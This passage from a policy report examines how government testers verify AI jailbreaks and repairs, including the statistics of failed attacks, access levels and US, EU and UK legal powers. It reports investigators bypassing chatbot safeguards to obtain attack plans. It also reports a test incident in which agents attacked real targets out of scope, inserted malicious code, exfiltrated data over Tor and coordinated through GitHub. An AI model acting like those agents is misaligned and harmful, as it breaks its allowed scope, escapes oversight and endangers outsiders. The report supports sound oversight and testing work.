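The task was also easier because nobody was defending the network and the testers had turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. But UK AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is what a government most needs to know about a jailbreak.

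A setup error could be even more misleading in a post-disclosure test. If the testers use an account on which the classifiers aren't running, every supposed bypass will seem to work. They can catch the mistake by first sending the forbidden requests without the bypass, as in the first row of the example, and checking that the model refuses.

### Retesting after the fix

The quickest way to check a fix is to run the old attack again, as developers routinely do. OpenAI checks that Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. But a classifier that stops the old attacks may still miss new ones, so outside testers need variants that the developer hasn't seen.

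Testers also need access to the final version. After UK AISI found its GPT-5.5 jailbreak, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, and the institute could not verify how well the final version worked, according to The Decoder. A developer in a hurry to release or restore a model has an incentive to keep adjusting the safeguards until the last moment, and the test results then apply to a version that won't be deployed.

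The retest should also include harmless requests. In the invented example, suppose the developer retrains its classifier and the bypass no longer unlocks any of the 40 tasks. The tester also sends 1,000 ordinary programming requests. The old classifier blocked 20 of them, and the new one blocks 80. The retraining has removed access to one task that the public couldn't already do, but it has also added 60 refusals per 1,000 harmless requests. Testers can measure both effects, but someone else has to decide whether the change is worthwhile.

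The accuracy of the false-positive count depends on how well the sample of harmless requests represents real use. Developers can sample from real requests, but a government tester usually has to write its own and may leave out the kinds of work that the new classifier disrupts most.

### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose a tester tries 300 variants of the bypass on the repaired model and all of them fail. If each try has the same chance of success, p, and the tries are independent, the probability of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is 5%. For n tries, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 tries, the bound is about 1%.

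So 300 failed attempts can't rule out a safeguard that lets through one attempt in a hundred. That rate matters because attackers can try more than once. If a filter blocks 99% of independent tries, the probability that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 tries it is about 95%. At OpenAI's refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker would have a 59% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries, but would still have to get past any classifiers.

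Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also gives this figure. It is less reassuring if one particular variant always gets through, because an attacker then has to find that variant only once. If the failures are scattered at random, the attacker has to keep trying for every new request.

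Real attackers also learn, which breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. They notice which request the classifier blocked, change it and try again, so each failure can make the next attempt more likely to succeed. In another invented example, the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point after every failure. The attacker then has an even chance of succeeding within 29 tries, compared with 69 if the chance had stayed at 1%.

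The assumption can also fail in the other direction. If a classifier always gives the same request the same score, sending that request 300 times amounts to a single trial. A developer may also suspend an account after a few suspicious requests, so the attacker never gets 100 tries. The 3/n rule works best when the tester draws varied attempts at random from a defined pool, and even then the bound applies only to that pool.

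Timm and colleagues compared jailbreaks assembled at random with jailbreaks assembled by experts. Of 1,000 assembled at random from a pool of known techniques, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts then assembled 500 from the same pool, of which 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. The experts' success rate was about 12 times as high on Grok and 26 times as high on Gemini, even though the study excluded attacks that adapt to the models' answers. Random search was still useful for finding weak spots, since it succeeded most often in the same fields as the experts did.

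None of these jailbreaks was universal on Fable 5. For the 1,000 random ones, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the rate of universal jailbreaks. That bound is low, but UK AISI's experts had already jailbroken the version of Fable 5 that Anthropic launched in June, and their first success took only hours.

### Expert hours as a measure of strength

For attackers who learn, the time they need is more informative than the number of tries. UK AISI therefore measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. It published these comparisons in December 2025:

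| What the institute compared | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Two companies' recent models, biological misuse | 30 minutes | About ten times as long |
| The same model, other misuse against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model against a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

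In the first comparison, the expert used a publicly known flaw to jailbreak the older model, which then complied with 98% of the forbidden requests. The newer model required a new and complex attack, after which it complied with 89%. The institute attributed the improvement to extra layers of safeguards.

Robustness varies as much between kinds of request as between companies. Xander Davies, who contributed to the institute's trends report, described the resulting confusion in a talk called *State of Jailbreaks*. A model can look robust in its developer's safety report, but people on social media may still get it to produce something offensive within hours, because the developer concentrated on a few dangerous subjects. A figure in expert hours therefore means little without the kind of request it applies to.

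The 2026 figures are for cybersecurity. UK AISI needed six hours to find its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April. According to CNAS's summary of Anthropic's model card, UK AISI needed hours to find one for Fable 5 that worked for a single answer, and days to extend it to long agent tasks. In the 2025 comparison, ten minutes was enough for misuse outside biology. Developers seem to have strengthened their cybersecurity safeguards since then, but the models and attacks differ too much to calculate a rate of improvement.

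The hours needed to find a jailbreak also depend on the attackers' skill and tools. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. Better tools can reduce the hours even if the safeguards stay the same, and in February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues instead estimate the financial cost. With random search, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could calculate only a minimum cost for those models.

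Once someone has reported a jailbreak, anyone who obtains the prompt may be able to use it in minutes, however long it took to find. The time it took still helps a government judge how quickly to act. If an expert found the jailbreak in ten minutes, other people have probably found it too, but if a skilled team needed several days, the developer may have time to fix the flaw before anyone else finds it.

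## What access government testers get to a model

Testers can reproduce a reported bypass with an ordinary subscription, but most of the later steps need the developer's help. Only the developer can switch off a closed model's safeguards or check whether other customers have already used the same bypass. Each further kind of access lets testers answer more questions but exposes the developer to more risk.

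| Access | What testers can find out | What the developer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Whether the bypass works on the public product | Little beyond bad publicity |
| Programming interface with relaxed limits | How often the bypass works, and on how many kinds of task | A thief using an account that the developer doesn't police |
| Safeguards-off version | What the model can do, and how much of that the bypass unlocks | Misuse of an unprotected model, or an accident with it |
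| The classifiers themselves | Which layer failed, and how a fix handles variants | A leak that helps attackers evade the classifiers |
| Internal documents and logs | What the developer meant to block, and whether anyone has already used the bypass | Loss of trade secrets and customers' privacy |
| The model's weights | Whether the safeguards survive further training | Permanent loss of control if a copy leaks |

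Testers can have one kind of access without the others. Downloading an open-weight model, for instance, doesn't give testers the developer's logs or internal policies. A government may have deep access to one company's model and only a subscription to a rival's, which makes the two models hard to compare.

### An ordinary account: the GAO tests

In April 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok as a customer would, trying to get plans for attacks out of them. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to find out how people could misuse commercial AI, and GAO published the results in November in *Artificial Intelligence*. Nobody had reported a particular flaw before these tests, but an agency could check a reported bypass in the same way.

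The investigators randomly assigned two products to a scenario about a homemade bomb and two to an attack on the electrical grid, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). They tested each product once, and GAO did not reveal which result came from which company. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the tests, says the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They first tried prompts from published research, which failed on all four products, and then improvised. They planned to end each test when the product gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

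All four products gave such information in less than 12 hours. Each product's safeguards reacted at some point, such as by refusing or removing material, but the investigators got past them with what GAO calls common techniques. They checked the plans by consulting experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visiting suggested locations. Mascaro (2026) reported in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that they found some mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place. GAO still judged the plans viable, meaning that a person could probably carry them out, not that an attack would succeed.

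This is good evidence that a customer could get past the safeguards of all four products in spring 2026, but much weaker evidence of how often customers would succeed. One success in one test is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5% for that product. If all four products were equally easy to get past, four successes in four tests would imply a rate of at least 47% at the same confidence level, but one test per product is too few to check that assumption.

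The tests also didn't measure how much the AI products improved on what investigators could do without them. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, and wrote that the products had turned it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months. But all four tests used AI, so they can't show how long the same investigators would have needed with a search engine.

An ordinary account also shows testers only what appears on the screen. The day after testing, two of the companies deleted parts of the chat history, and according to Brinsa, GAO could not tell whether a safeguard or an error caused the deletions. The companies could presumably have found out from their own records. OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and that three fell short of its current policy. This was the company's assessment of its own product, but the result is compatible with GAO's, because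 answers that look acceptable individually can add up to a harmful plan.

The other developers replied in more general terms. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system but said it could not verify GAO's findings, Mascaro reported. It is unclear why, since GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them and OpenAI was able to review hundreds of responses. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. All four companies said they had made improvements since the spring, and GAO could check this by running the tests again.

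Because the testing was covert, the companies could not treat the investigators differently from other customers, even by accident, an advantage that deeper access can't offer.

### Automated access and safeguards-off versions

GAO's investigators started with free accounts and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok subscriptions to get higher usage limits. Even paid accounts are poorly suited to a test with hundreds of trials, because a person has to type the prompts. Repeating each of the four tests ten times by hand could have taken up to 480 hours.

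An application programming interface (API) lets the testers' software send requests directly to the model and record every answer. This makes it practical to try a bypass on many tasks and to estimate how often it works. Developers normally limit the number of requests and may suspend an account that keeps sending forbidden ones, so testers need an exemption.

The exemption removes one of the product's safeguards, which can make a bypass look more useful than it is. Suppose a bypass has a 1 in 50 chance of working on each independent try. An exempt tester who tries it 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing it work, while a customer whom the developer suspends after five tries has only about a 10% chance. Testers therefore also need an ordinary account, to see how far an attacker would get before the developer intervened. They also have to protect the exempt account, since anyone who stole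 its password could attack the model without being suspended.

Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to give the US government versions of their models with few or no safeguards, and Anthropic and OpenAI accepted similar terms in 2024, according to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. As a trusted testing partner, Britain's AI Security Institute can disable developers' cyber classifiers itself.

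"Safeguards-off" can mean different things, because switching off a model's classifiers doesn't undo the training that makes it refuse some requests. If the model still refuses part of a test, its score will understate what it can do, so testers should state which safeguards they disabled and count the remaining refusals.

### Classifiers, internal documents and logs

In September 2025 Anthropic described giving government testers unusually deep access. CAISI and UK AISI could test its Claude models at different stages of development, along with the classifier system that protects them, and had the system's rules and grading criteria, according to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*. Early access gives the developer time to redesign a weak safeguard.

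A tester who attacks only the complete product may see that a request failed without knowing why. With separate access to the classifier, the tester can find out whether the classifier blocked the request or the model refused it. If the classifier missed a dangerous request and only the model's training stopped it, one layer has failed, and a test of the complete product could easily miss this. An attacker could use the same knowledge to find the weak layer, so a leak from the testers could weaken the public product's protection until the developer retrained the classifier.

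OpenAI gave UK AISI a similar range of material between May and August 2025, when the institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop reported that the material included prototypes of unreleased safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and OpenAI's safety-monitoring models. With the policy guidance, testers can tell whether a safeguard failed or was never meant to apply to a request. That affects the repair, because retraining a classifier on the same rules won't help if the rules left out the danger.

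UK AISI has continued to examine systems that outside customers cannot access. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the internal monitors of leading AI companies.

After a jailbreak is reported, customers' conversation logs may be the most useful internal records, because they can show whether anyone has already used the jailbreak. They can also contain business secrets, medical questions and anything else customers typed. CyberScoop mentions no customer logs among the material the companies handed over in 2025. Instead of handing over logs, a developer could search them itself and give the agency a count of suspicious cases with a few anonymised examples. That would protect most customers' privacy, but the agency would have to trust the developer's search.

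### Weights and the test of Kimi K3

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer or train it further to remove its safeguards. Government testers can use the weights to find out how hard the safeguards are to remove. In October 2026 UK AISI reported on biological models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but its effects did not necessarily survive further training.

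Handing over the weights is the most dangerous way to give testers access to a closed model. A developer can cancel an account or change a classifier after a leak, but it can't recall a copied model. The weights are also the developer's most valuable commercial secret. Testers can do most of the work on a reported jailbreak without the weights, because they usually need to find out what people can do with the public product.

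CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 without waiting for its weights, although open weights should make a foreign developer's model easy to test. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The agencies published their joint assessment on 23 July, so they almost certainly tested a copy on servers belonging to Moonshot or another company. They have not said whose servers they used or on what terms. They could have tested the model without Moonshot's cooperation, since it had already been released.

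NIST says only that the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited the agencies to a selection of cyber tests. The agencies may have wanted to keep their private test tasks secret. A company that runs a model on its own servers can normally read what users send to it, so Moonshot might have been able to train its next model on any private tasks the agencies used.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in June. In the most serious result, a model runs code of the attacker's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the most capable models did it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

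The agencies also had Kimi K3 attack The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a planted 32-step route through it. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route. The results were:

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole route in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models had completed it in six and seven out of ten. One success in ten gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 40% for the success rate (Wilson method). The average step reached is more informative because it also reflects how far the failed attempts got. The network had no defenders, so even a complete success doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company.

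The agencies disabled safeguards on the American models for these tests, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal with no special access might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Governments can now run the model on their own machines and test it on secret tasks without showing those tasks to the company. The AI Security Institute had already planned to give it the same tests as other open-weight models once the weights were public.

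### Who inside government gets access

American developers deal mainly with CAISI, but CAISI shares the work with other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) group. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* lists members from the Commerce, Defense (now War), Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI oversees the group, which can respond quickly and draw on specialists that CAISI lacks. That would help in a test after a disclosure, because nobody knows in advance whether the urgent question will be about software or a biological virus.

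Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft joined the government's programme for testing unreleased models only in May 2026, Rozen and Godoy reported in *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft*. The companies have good reason to ask how many agencies will see what they hand over. Each additional agency brings expertise, but also more people who know how to get past a safeguard the developer has not yet repaired.

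Some agencies also use the models to test their own defences. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic and American intelligence agencies had tried the company's Mythos model on highly sensitive government computer systems (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The model identified vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, had told a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

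The US government can also restrict access for foreigners. Finley reported that its June 2026 order required Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Read literally, the order would have shut out UK AISI's British staff when an independent assessment of Fable 5's safeguards would have been most useful. It would also have shut out Anthropic's own foreign employees, including any who were working on the repair. It is unclear how strictly officials applied the order to either group. By late July, UK AISI was running Mythos 5 with its cyber classifiers off, in tests that went badly wrong.

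### UK AISI's July 2026 incident

The institute was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one when its agents targeted real people and organisations. It had tested seven models on the two ranges. It reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in ten of them. The most serious was the attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project.

The AI Security Institute attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The 21% may overstate how often Mythos 5 would do this on its own, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused accounts and files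 it had left behind.

The agents used the internet connection that the testers had given them and did not break out of their isolated environment, so the danger came from combining a model without classifiers with an open connection. According to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they could not do online. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. That error can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

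The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but the institute did not notice it until 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Later that day the institute cut off every user's access to the models it had been testing and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

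The institute found no evidence of real harm, but this was partly because people outside it were careful. A maintainer of the software project rejected the malicious code, and another person, suspicious of it, opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. The institute acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding.

The incident also showed the risk to a developer of letting someone else run its model without safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was running the test, but their models acted against outsiders, and some of the activity broke GitHub's terms of service. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on the testing procedures and safeguards, so each side had different expectations of how tests with internet access would run (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models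 hacking during testing*, 2026). An agreement to provide a model without safeguards should settle in advance whether the model may go online, who watches it and who can stop the test.

In April UK AISI had already reported that an agent inside one of its isolated environments had worked out the institute's name and identified a member of staff, despite measures to prevent this. After the July incident, the institute admitted that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable.

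Testers now have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. The institute also tightened its network controls, introduced live monitoring, and added checks that each task can be solved within the rules. It started auditing past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, and planned an independent review by METR. Real attackers can use the whole internet, so a test that blocks too much of it may understate what a model can do.

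On 1 October UK AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. It had also begun testing for the same behaviour in simulations, where an agent can't reach real people. In September it had reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models. By November the institute was again running OpenAI's newest models with their cyber safeguards off for the Zero Energy test.

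## Legal powers to test a model and to act on the result

Governments have obtained most of their access to closed models by agreement. If a developer refuses to cooperate or disputes what the testers found, a government may need legal powers. These could include powers to test a model over the developer's objections, to make the developer fix a confirmed flaw, and to limit who may use the model or take it off the market.

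| Power | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand access | No, developers grant it by agreement | Yes, since August 2026 | No, developers grant it by agreement |
| Demand a fix | Not directly | Yes, if an evaluation raises serious concern | No |
| Restrict a model | Used in June 2026 through export controls, on disputed legal grounds | Yes | UK AISI has no such power |

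The American combination is odd, because officials could take a model away from the public without having any right to test it first.

### The American testing agreements

CAISI, under its earlier name, announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had never seen.

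The agreements cover assessment after release, so they appear to apply to a reported jailbreak. NIST also says they are flexible enough for the government to respond rapidly to advances in AI, which should help when a report arrives unexpectedly. But NIST's announcement mentions no duty to hand over a model within a set time after such a report. It describes the changes that follow from testing as "voluntary product improvements", so a developer that disagreed with CAISI about a flaw could apparently leave it unfixed.

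The government used to have slightly more power. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make developers of the most powerful models report their red-teaming results. It did not require them to let officials test the models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a 2025 bill in Congress, would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. These evaluations might catch some flaws early, but the bill would not give the government a right to test a model after someone reports a jailbreak.

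### The order of 2 June and the unpublished framework

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing new models. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model under development counted as a "covered frontier model", meaning one with cyber capabilities above a classified threshold. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, who may get it some time before the public does.

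This part of the order does not cover flaws reported after release. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply at any stage to a jailbreak that unlocked help with biological weapons. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers may decline to take part and that the review period may be too short to identify the risks.

Another part of the order created an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real and help distribute patches (Federal Register). The Treasury leads it, together with the NSA and other agencies. These vulnerabilities are bugs in ordinary software, and the order doesn't mention jailbreaks. If a jailbroken model produced a list of unknown bugs, the clearinghouse could help to get them fixed, but the developer would still be responsible for dealing with the jailbreak itself. Companies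 take part voluntarily, and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

The White House also launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate cyberdefence that uses AI. According to The Next Web, Gold Eagle finds vulnerabilities, and its companion, the testing framework, determines which models the government should review before release.

A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was finished by its deadline, but the administration would not disclose its contents or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Staff met companies the next day. Three unnamed sources said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). CBS News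 reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. In November, the administration declined to produce documents about it.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people who had been told what to expect. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably resemble the evaluations already under way. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks and are run before its release. The order did not ask for rules on flaws reported later, but officials may have added some.

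Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers could train their models on published test tasks, and a detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help criminals. These risks don't explain why the administration also withholds the procedure. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use or who the trusted partners are. A company left out of the briefing also has to decide whether to join the scheme without having read it.

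### Restricting a model through export controls

Export-control law lets the US government stop companies from sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rules. BIS can send a single company a confidential "is informed" letter saying that the company now needs a licence to export a particular item. Anthropic received one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June.

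Before BIS sends such a letter, officials must judge that exports of the item carry a certain kind of risk, but they do not have to run any tests, such as reproducing a jailbreak or measuring how much capability it adds. The letter to Anthropic cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule about military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, says the letter did not explain which of those uses the two models made possible.

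The restriction was much broader than the military-intelligence rule. It applied to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Under the export regulations, that term covers anyone who is not an American citizen or lawful resident, as well as organisations incorporated abroad.

It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as "exporting" it. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Fable 5 users send requests and get answers without seeing the model's weights or source code.

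The Commerce Department's best response is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access to the answers begins to look like access to the technology. The Harvard essay counters by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers can, with difficulty, work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States expressly excludes finished programs.

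The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. The argument would suit a jailbreak well, since the danger lies in particular answers. But the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify any such answers or items.

The letter had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's own foreign employees, because access to a model's weights probably counts as a release. The law therefore applies more clearly to engineers who might repair a jailbreak than to customers who might use one.

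Other laws don't fit much better. BIS could in principle add models to its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have covered model weights. Treasury sanctions already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers may count as such materials. Legion Legaltech sued over the restriction on 23 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 eight days later, so the courts may never have to decide these questions in this case.

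Even a restriction with a weak legal basis gives the government a way to get a vulnerability fixed, because officials can make the repair a condition of lifting the restriction. This works only while the developer controls access to the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose that control once they publish the weights, although export controls can still work at certain other points.

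### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the government now decides when companies may release their most powerful models. Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. He makes the case at greater length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress. He accepts that no single step created such a system, and bases his argument on the steps taken together.

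His main evidence after the Fable 5 restriction is the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE, reports that OpenAI also said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

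Conner thinks OpenAI complied partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, since OpenAI described only a request and it isn't known how officials would have reacted to a refusal. People with quite different politics have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, said on the day of OpenAI's limited release that the order had really established involuntary preapproval.

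The order's section on new models states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets this as ruling out "an FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It adds that the same section sets up the measurements that a compulsory system would need. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system through this order because he invoked no statute that allows one, and that courts would quickly stop any attempt.

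These replies are right about the order, but its disclaimer covers only one section, and the order expressly leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Those powers include export controls, which BIS used to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. Courts also offer limited protection, because a company that agrees to an informal request has little to challenge.

Calling the arrangement "licensing" may make it sound more orderly than it is. Under an ordinary licensing system, a company can read the criteria, apply, get a decision and appeal against it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the American version "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", while noting that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The most important missing rule is one that sets which test results after a reported jailbreak would justify a restriction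 and which would end it.

Conner accepts that the restriction on Anthropic may have been legitimate, and proposes that Congress give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. He describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at such a law. A statute of this kind could also require the government to test a model within a fixed time after restricting it.

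### The halt to CAISI's publications

The public could more easily judge a restriction if it could read the tests behind it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that Trump administration officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the executive order. Gizmodo described a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. Senator Budd addressed his letter of protest to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser (Office of Senator Budd).

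The stated reason for the pause should have been much weaker by August, when the order's last deadlines passed and the White House declared the framework complete. The pause was reportedly still in place in November.

Officials needed no special legal power to withhold the test results, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department. The testing agreements do not prevent this either. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, so neither the companies nor the public could insist on publication.

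### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Outside auditors may also provide evidence. The White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed with Trump in September.

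Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply. An auditor could usefully check whether a company records jailbreak reports and retests its fixes. But an audit is not a government test, and a voluntary commitment doesn't give officials the right to demand access or a fix.

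### What the European Commission can demand

The European Union has all three powers in a single law, the AI Act. It covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and also requires developers of the most capable ones to test them against attack, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

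The European Commission normally starts by requiring a developer to hand over information about its model, under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. If that isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying, Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a large-scale risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientific experts. A credible report of a serious jailbreak could lead to such a warning.

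To evaluate a model, the Commission can demand access to it, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. It has to give its reasons and set a time limit. The article doesn't mention versions of the model with safeguards turned off, but its wording seems broad enough to include them. A developer might still argue that a request went further than the evaluation needed.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about harm on a European scale. A narrow jailbreak that adds almost nothing to what public tools can do would probably not meet that standard. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is the closest European equivalent to the American restriction on Fable 5, but it is part of a published law written for AI models.

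A developer that refuses access or ignores a required measure can be fined. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The 3% limit applies to companies with turnover above €500 million, so a company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

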